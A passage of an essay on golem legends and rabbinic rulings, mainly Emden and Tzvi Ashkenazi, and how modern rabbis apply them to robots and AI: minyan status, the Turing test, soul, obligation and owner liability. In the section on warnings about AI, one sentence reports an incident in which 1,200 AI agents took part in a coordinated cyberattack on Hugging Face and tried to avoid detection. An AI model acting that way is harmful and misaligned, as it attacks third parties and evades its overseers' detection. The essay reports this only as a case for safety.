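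The Prague legend is much younger. Jacob Grimm published the Polish story in 1808, but the earliest known printed versions with the Maharal date from the 1830s. In later tellings the Maharal's golem defends the Jews of Prague against the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murder Christians for ritual purposes. The Seforim Blog's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* (2010) objects that neither the Maharal nor his contemporaries and disciples wrote anything about his stopping such an accusation. Yudel Rosenberg's supposed eyewitness account, published in 1909, is a hoax. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, the two legends were equally popular in the nineteenth century, and the Prague version displaced the Polish one around 1900. Gershom Scholem, the leading twentieth-century scholar of Jewish mysticism, thought it very unlikely that the Prague legend arose independently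 of the Chelm one.

### Danger as a legal argument

Azulai's suggestion that Rabbi Zeira destroyed Rava's man out of fear undercuts Tzvi Ashkenazi's proof, because a golem can be both useful and too dangerous to keep. The family story makes this objection particularly hard for Ashkenazi to answer. If Emden reports his father accurately, Ashkenazi knew that Eliyahu, a pious rabbi, had destroyed his golem out of fear, and he mentioned that golem in the opening lines of his responsum. Eliyahu's act does not show that his golem was useless. Ashkenazi could reply that Rava's man had shown no sign of growing, but he does not discuss the possibility.

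In his dream journal, Tzadok ha-Kohen of Lublin suggested that Rabbi Zeira feared the man would become harmful "when it would grow a little larger". Citing Emden's story, he added that by then even its maker might struggle to return it to dust, since it could injure him too. He concluded that people should make such a being only for a particular need and unmake it immediately afterward.

Tzadok thought the same danger explained why Rav Hanina and Rav Oshaya made their calf on the eve of the Sabbath. Had they made it earlier in the week, it would have kept growing, and they would have had to destroy it before they could eat it. Solomon ibn Adret had explained the habit differently, saying that Sefer Yetzirah had this power only on Fridays. The Talmud does not explicitly support either explanation. It also does not mention that Rava's man or the calf grew, so Tzadok's general rule extends a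 feature of one golem in one legend to everything people make in this way.

Tzadok's rule restricts making golems without forbidding it. But Tzadok also thought that Rava's man might have been fully intelligent. Following his rule could then mean making a fully intelligent being for a task and destroying it afterward, which would be troubling unless something like Tzvi Ashkenazi's womb rule already excluded such beings from the ban on bloodshed.

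### Warnings about AI

Emden's ruling would be the same without the story, and he draws no law from it. The story can show that learned Jews of his time took seriously the idea that a maker might lose control of what he had made. It also illustrates that stopping something may become more dangerous the longer its maker waits. But it is not evidence of how often such things happen, or a reason to expect a machine to behave like a golem. Tzadok could derive a rule from it only by adding his own reading of the Talmud.

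Jeremy Dauber, a scholar of Yiddish literature, thinks the story suggests that technology contains the germ of its own catastrophic failure. He reasons that making a golem requires the divine name, and that anyone who uses the name loses control because it "transcends your control to begin with." He compares the golem's growth to "too much computing power". His reading relies on a version in which the name on the golem's forehead makes it grow, but in the responsum, Emden mentions the name only when Eliyahu removes it. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the story of the sages Rav Hanina and Rav Oshaya, who made a calf every week and ate it without incident.

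Dauber also credits the full story to Tzvi Ashkenazi's responsum. The opening of his quotation comes from there, but the growth, the fear and the scratched face, which follow an ellipsis, do not. The mistake affects his claim that the story predates Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) by more than a century. Ashkenazi's responsum of 1712 does, but Emden printed his account only fifty to seventy years before the novel.

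Joshua J. Freundel, an attorney, opens "Grappling with the AI Golem", an essay in The Jewish Press, with Emden's story and the Maharal's golem. He takes them as proof that Jewish tradition recognizes the danger of artificial humanlike intelligences. The Prague legend probably derives from the Chelm one, so the two stories together are weaker evidence than they seem. Freundel wants Modern Orthodox leaders to work out a Jewish ethic of AI before the golem "grows too big to be contained". But most of the problems he lists are not about containment. He worries that chatbots will replace the toil of study and the rabbi's role in deciding law, that they make mistakes, and that their makers have taken other people's work. These are serious concerns, but a golem that might destroy the world is an odd symbol for them. Freundel does not want a ban like the one he reports from the strictly Orthodox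 community, which he thinks would not work in his own.

Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli rabbi who writes on ethics, starts from the opposite presumption. In a 2017 answer about AI, he wrote that research has no limits in principle, because God made human beings in his own image and left them a world "to make". Research is therefore permitted unless someone can point unambiguously to the harm it will cause. Eliyahu's fear would probably not have met that standard, although Cherlow was discussing whether to begin such work and Eliyahu had to decide whether to let it continue. Cherlow also held, as Grossman notes, that AI equal to human intelligence "will never be created", so his answer offers little guidance to anyone who expects researchers to create it.

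Other writers criticize Jewish discussions of AI for what they leave out. A contributor to Jewish Vues is frustrated that so many of them begin, and often end, with the halakhic status of a golem. Rabbi Max Hollander (2026), in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, complains that they dwell on what it means to be human and on practical uses, and neglect the duty to make sure the technology is safe. He points to a July 2026 incident in which 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a coordinated cyberattack on the software company Hugging Face and tried to avoid detection. Hollander wants Jewish communities to campaign for regulation as they have for civil rights. Emden's responsum is relevant to both the golem's status and its danger, but the legal debate that followed was mostly about its status. Azulai raised the danger only to explain what Rabbi Zeira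 did, while Tzadok went on to ask what people should make and how long they should keep it.

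## How modern rabbinic authors apply these texts to robots and AI

Rabbis who write about robots mostly ask about status, as Tzvi Ashkenazi did about golems, but they disagree about what determines it. Some look at how the machine behaves, others at where it came from, whether it has a soul or whether the commandments bind it. Emden is most useful to the first group, because he judged Rava's man by its behaviour, yet few of these authors cite him.

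### Conversation as a test

Azriel Rosenfeld, an ordained rabbi and research professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, is the earliest of these authors and makes the most use of Emden. In *Religion and the Robot* (1966), he asked whether a robot could convert to Judaism. By "robot" he meant a computer that passes Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator converses with it by teletype and cannot discover, however long he tries, that he isn't talking to a person.

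Rosenfeld considered whether human parents, human form or intelligence makes someone human. He dismissed form first, because Eleazar Fleckeles of Prague (1754–1826) had ruled that causing the death of a baby born with a severely deformed face, even indirectly, would be murder. Someone born to human parents does not need intelligence to count as human either. Jacob Hagiz once doubted whether killing a heresh (deaf-mute) or a person of unsound mind carried a penalty, but the *Mishnah Berurah* rejects the doubt, and Emden takes the killer's guilt for granted. Human parentage is therefore sufficient, and Rosenfeld turned to the golem to find out whether it is also necessary.

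Emden, Azulai, Leib Katz and other later rabbis all looked for further reasons to exclude Rava's man from the minyan. None of them objected that it had no human parents, but nearly all pointed out that it had no intelligence. Rosenfeld inferred from this that an intelligent golem "might well have been regarded as human", and that the same applied to a robot that could have answered Rabbi Zeira.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Emden compared the golem with people who are excluded although they were born Jews, so he had no need to discuss its parents. Rosenfeld also cites fewer independent opinions than he appears to. He takes two of them from Azulai's books, and he counts *Mar'it Ayin* as a separate authority, although Grossman cites it as Azulai's own work. He also reports that Tzvi Ashkenazi found the golem not to be legally human, but in responsum 93 Ashkenazi concludes only that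 it cannot complete a quorum.

Rosenfeld's translation of Emden includes lines that Grossman's leaves out. After the comparison with a trained dog, Emden writes that the life of Rava's man "is like the life of an animal" and that he is "no more than an animal in human shape." These lines support Bleich's listing of Emden among those who give a golem the status of an animal.

Rosenfeld found that commentators disagreed about whether anyone could make an intelligent golem. Samuel Eidels wrote that Rava could not create the power of speech, but the medieval commentary *Yad Ramah* states only that Rava "was not aided from above" to provide it, which leaves room for someone else to succeed. Rosenfeld advised waiting to see what AI research would accomplish. In a later article, *Human Identity*, he again thought that a golem might be human in halakhah, particularly if it was intelligent.

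Mark Goldfeder, an Orthodox rabbi then at Emory University's Center for the Study of Law and Religion, gave more weight to appearance. He explained his view in a 2014 JTA interview, *Should robots count in a minyan?*, just after a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had persuaded a third of a panel that it was human. Goldfeder relied on a passage in the Jerusalem Talmud, the version compiled in the land of Israel, which he took to mean that context decides doubtful cases. On this reading, halakhah might treat something as human if its looks and actions make him think it might be human. He added an ethical reason, that nobody may start poking such a being to see if it bleeds. He stressed that all of this was theoretical.

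Goldfeder reported that rabbis had asked why destroying the golem was not wasteful, since it might have counted in a minyan. This is a version of Tzvi Ashkenazi's argument about usefulness, though Goldfeder named neither him nor his son Emden. Goldfeder thought the literature left open "the possibility of a better golem counting", and that a golem made by a Jew would presumably be Jewish. Ashkenazi was more careful, considering that possibility only for a righteous maker and never deciding it.

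Goldfeder also described Rabbi Zeira's conversation as a Turing test that the golem failed. A Rabbi Blausten made the same comparison at a 2017 discussion reported by The Jewish Chronicle. His colleague Rabbi Even David maintained there that a golem is alive in Jewish law. The Turing test comparison holds only for a failed test. Rabbi Zeira concluded from the man's silence that someone had made him, but nothing in the Talmud suggests that he would have accepted a fluent answer as proof that no one had.

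### Birth, moral intelligence or offspring

In 2003 John Loike, a biologist, and Moshe Tendler, a rabbi who also taught biology, proposed a broader definition. A class sheet on Sefaria quotes it. A human being must have at least one of three characteristics:

- having formed within a human or been born from one
- "expressing moral intelligence"
- being able to produce offspring with a human

Loike and Tendler's definition mentions neither Emden nor his father, Tzvi Ashkenazi, but its first item resembles the womb rule. Ashkenazi treated formation inside a human as indispensable, at least for the law of murder, whereas Loike and Tendler allow two alternatives. A computer fails the tests of birth and fertility, so its status would depend entirely on moral intelligence. This is hard to judge, because a program can explain why theft is wrong without caring whether anyone steals. If moral intelligence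 means something like da'at, the ability to act responsibly, a good explanation is not enough to establish it.

Grossman draws on Gersonides, a fourteenth-century philosopher who thought that free will follows necessarily from intelligence. Gersonides believed that the heavenly intelligences, which move the spheres in his astronomy, also have free choice but always choose the good because they have no bodily nature to pull them away from it. Grossman infers that Gersonides would grant free will to a truly intelligent machine. Grossman is unsure whether the machine would also have human urges, since it is made of ordinary matter but might be less bound up with that matter than people are with their bodies.

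In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), Daniel Nevins asked whether an artificial agent could conceivably be treated as a person, or as a Jew. The Conservative movement's law committee approved the responsum by eighteen votes to none. Nevins introduced the problem through machine ethics instead of golems, using a scale devised by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. At the bottom is a machine whose designers have built moral limits into it, such as an autopilot that never banks too steeply for its passengers. Further up are systems that can assess some of the moral aspects of what they do. At the top is full moral agency, which Nevins thought impossible for the machines of 2019.

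The scale makes Loike and Tendler's second criterion somewhat more specific, though it doesn't set the point at which a machine would become a person. Nevins also reports that some ethicists object that moral reasoning needs a body that can suffer and die, which would keep most machines well below the top of the scale. He warns that AI "may be smart without ever becoming conscious."

### Soul and obligation

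Those who define a human being by the soul treat the ability to talk well as weak evidence of being human. Sholom Dovber of Lubavitch, who led the Chabad Hasidic movement around 1900, asked why Jewish tradition calls the human being a "speaker" instead of "one who understands", when some people cannot talk. He answered that the word refers to a power of speech rooted in the essence of the soul, deeper than intellect. On this view, a machine might produce any number of sentences without having that power, but no observation could show whether it had it. Rosenfeld had seen this problem and proposed intelligence as the visible sign of a soul that nobody can detect directly.

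Emden gives this approach some support, because he also quotes kabbalists who held that only God can draw a human soul down from heaven. So does his brother, Avraham Meshulam Zalman. Grossman attributes the addendum on Cordovero to their father, Tzvi Ashkenazi, but he found it in a volume named after Avraham, *Divrei Rabbeinu Meshulam*, so Avraham may have written it.

Yuval Cherlow predicts that human-level AI will never exist and calls this the "accepted faith-based position." He adds that intelligence is only part of what makes someone human. This second point is safer, because he could still hold it if engineers refuted his prediction by building such a machine. Grossman, who quotes both Emden and Tzvi Ashkenazi at length, finds no core dogma on the matter. He concludes that Jewish theology could probably accommodate a machine with general intelligence with little trouble. He also concludes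 that the dispute over whether one is possible can't be resolved until somebody builds it, and he proposes no test of his own.

Whether the commandments bind a being is a separate question from whether it has a soul, although Tzadok ha-Kohen connected the two when he argued that the commandments do not bind a golem. Gil Student, an Orthodox rabbi who edits the website Torah Musings, discusses another possible exemption in *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (The Jewish Link, 2025). Elchanan Wasserman, a twentieth-century Talmudist, suggested that righteous people who rise from the dead in the days of the Messiah will be exempt from the commandments, since the Talmud teaches that death ends a person's obligations. Moses would then be a Jew with no duty to eat matzah on Passover, but Student finds it hard to imagine that he would also be free to steal.

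Student's solution draws on Nissim Gaon, an eleventh-century scholar in Tunisia, who held that laws which reason can discover bind people without a command. If so, a reasoning golem or AI might have a duty not to murder or steal, and people might have a duty not to harm it, even though it would be neither human nor Jewish. It still could not join a minyan. Student cites Tzvi Ashkenazi in the essay but not Emden.

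### If a chatbot answered Rabbi Zeira

If Rava had sent Rabbi Zeira a chatbot that replied to everything he said, Rabbi Zeira would have had no silence to interpret. By October 2026 AI models could answer questions very well, including questions of halakhah, as Mois Navon observed in ynet's *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (2026) ("People form an emotional bond with AI, but AI is not alive").

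Emden would lose his evidence if he were faced with a chatbot. He would also have to deal with his own remark that Rava's man would have been capable of speech if it could hear, since the chatbot takes in words and responds to them. He could still compare the chatbot to the trained dog and say that it answers only because its makers trained it to. As with Schick's verdict on the deaf pupils, he would need a separate reason to think it lacked understanding.

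Navon, a rabbi and former senior engineer at Mobileye, the Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, now heads a centre for AI ethics and Jewish philosophy at Bar-Ilan University. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, invited him to San Francisco with a group of scholars from several religions. According to Navon, the researcher Chris Olah showed the group that Anthropic could locate the activity in Claude that accompanies states such as love or anger, and turn it up or down. Navon told ynet that this was only a functional psychology, and that the model works by statistics and has no subjective experience. He also told Anthropic's founders that if the company believed Claude was human, it was employing slaves.

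Navon's test is consciousness. In his academic work he distinguishes a mind that can think about things, as a dog thinks about a bone, from one that can also think about its own thoughts. He identifies the first with the animal soul of Jewish tradition and the second with the human soul. An AI would need the second kind of mind, with real experience, to be like a human being. Navon relies on the golem for this, treating Rabbi Zeira's conversation as a forerunner of Turing's test and giving the Talmud's story more authority than the later mystical legends. He thanks "my Golem teacher" in his doctoral thesis, *The Moral Status of AI*.

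The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham makes a similar argument without referring to the dog. He argues that intelligence is a way of acting, not merely success at solving problems, and that rational action requires consciousness. Both men support Emden's reply better than he did, but neither explains how Rabbi Zeira could have checked.

The other golem rulings would fare differently:

| Authority | What fluent answers would change | What would still stand in the way |
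|---|---|---|
| Azulai | The chatbot would not be mute, so it would not have the status of a heresh | He assumed for argument's sake that Rava's man was human |
| Eidels | He took speech to be the power of the higher soul, so he would have to explain the answers | He could deny that they were real speech |
| Leiner | The chatbot would seem to have the ability that Rava's man lacked | A full human being needs a perfectly righteous maker |
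| Tzvi Ashkenazi | If Rabbi Zeira let the chatbot be, the proof from its destruction would disappear | No one formed it in a womb, so deleting it would not be murder |

Tzvi Ashkenazi's original question, whether such a being belongs to the children of Israel, would also be open again. His argument from the handiwork of the righteous fits a single pious maker much better than a company with thousands of employees. Conversion, which Rosenfeld raised, is another route, but it ordinarily requires immersion in water, and a program has no body to immerse. Even if a chatbot counted as Jewish, it would face Tzadok's objection that the commandments do not bind it. So the answers remove Emden's reason for excluding the machine but leave several others in place.

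### Clay and code

Unlike a golem, software has no body of its own, and engineers make it by ordinary means rather than with holy names or letters. Mosaic's *Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI* (2024) calls the golem's usefulness as a stand-in for AI "debatable" and criticizes Jewish writers on the subject for showing little sign of reading one another.

Rosenfeld saw little ground for giving golems a different status according to how they were made, since commentators variously explain Rava's deed by holy names, magic and nature. Shem Tov ibn Shaprut, a medieval Spanish writer whom Rosenfeld quotes, thought that "Sefer Yetzirah" in this story refers to natural science. Menahem Meiri, in thirteenth-century Provence, held that Rav Hanina and Rav Oshaya made their calf by natural action, and that according to books of science it was not impossible to produce creatures without sexual reproduction.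 Asher Weiss finds this baffling. He cites a midrash, a rabbinic commentary on Scripture, according to which all the people in the world together could not put a soul into a single gnat. Grossman replies that one such passage is a poor basis for a binding doctrine.

A better objection to comparing a chatbot with a golem is that a chatbot has no body. Student develops this objection in a companion essay, The Jewish Vues' *AI, Golem and Frankenstein's Monster*, which names neither Emden nor his father. He starts from a later version of Bleich's classification, in which a golem may be a Jew, a non-Jewish person, an animal or an inanimate object. He argues that halakhah has precedents for people who cannot speak, but none for a human being who exists only through digital communication. Nor is a chatbot an animal, since it does not move or have a life force, so he classes it as an inanimate object.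 The argument is strong against a program on a screen, but it would lose much of its force if someone put the same program in a convincing robot. Student accepts this and reserves the golem comparison for embodied machines with general intelligence.

By June 2026, Student had reached a firmer position. In *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age* (2026), he calls AI a tool and compares it to the first metalwork in Genesis, which a midrash associates with weapons. In his view, even an AI that reasons and acts with its own purpose would remain something people made. "Capability is not humanity," he writes in the full text, which The Jewish Vues also carries. He thinks any definition of a human being based on a function such as speech or consciousness could fail as machines improve, and he defines a human being by birth, a soul and responsibility before God.

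Student has a point about functions, since speech no longer distinguishes people from machines and a definition based on birth would avoid that problem. But the texts don't support his claim that halakhic authorities agree that a golem is not human, and that the reason is who made it rather than what it does. Emden, Eidels and Leiner all argued from the failure of Rava's man to speak, and Tzadok considered it human. Tzvi Ashkenazi's womb rule comes closest to Student's definition.

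Student's 2025 essay gives the best reply to the objection that AI isn't a golem. Despite his frustration with the golem debate, he grants that the analogy, though incomplete, "helps us ask the right questions." If intelligence decides whether a golem counts, a judge can ask whether a program is intelligent without believing that programs and golems are alike. In the Jewish Journal article, Yosie Levine observes that Tzvi Ashkenazi's responsum has become newly relevant in this way to clones as well as robots. The criteria still need independent support because, as Student points out, these arguments fall short of normal halakhic reasoning and come from stories that nobody has to take literally.

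Another response is to rely on the legends rather than the law. *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks* argues that the golem and dybbuk traditions offer guidance that halakhic models do not, which is to embrace the technology while setting limits on it. In Jewish folklore, a dybbuk is the spirit of a dead person that possesses a living one. It has no body of its own, so it resembles software in a way that a golem does not. But such general advice would hardly help a judge decide a particular case.

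How an AI is classified affects who is liable for the damage it does. In the Mishnah, owners pay for harm done by an ox but not for harm done by a slave, because a slave has intelligence and could burn a neighbour's grain to ruin his master. Grossman suggests that the same reasoning might exempt the owner of a truly intelligent AI, which could do damage to punish him. Student classes present-day AI as an object, which raises a different exemption, since owners generally do not pay for damage that their property causes indirectly. Both are uneasy with these exemptions and cite a medieval opinion that the sages imposed payment for some indirect damage because it was common. Student concludes that owners should pay for the typical and foreseeable harm their AI does. Grossman sees a strong public interest in making either the owner or the maker pay, since otherwise nobody would have a reason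 to make the machines safe.
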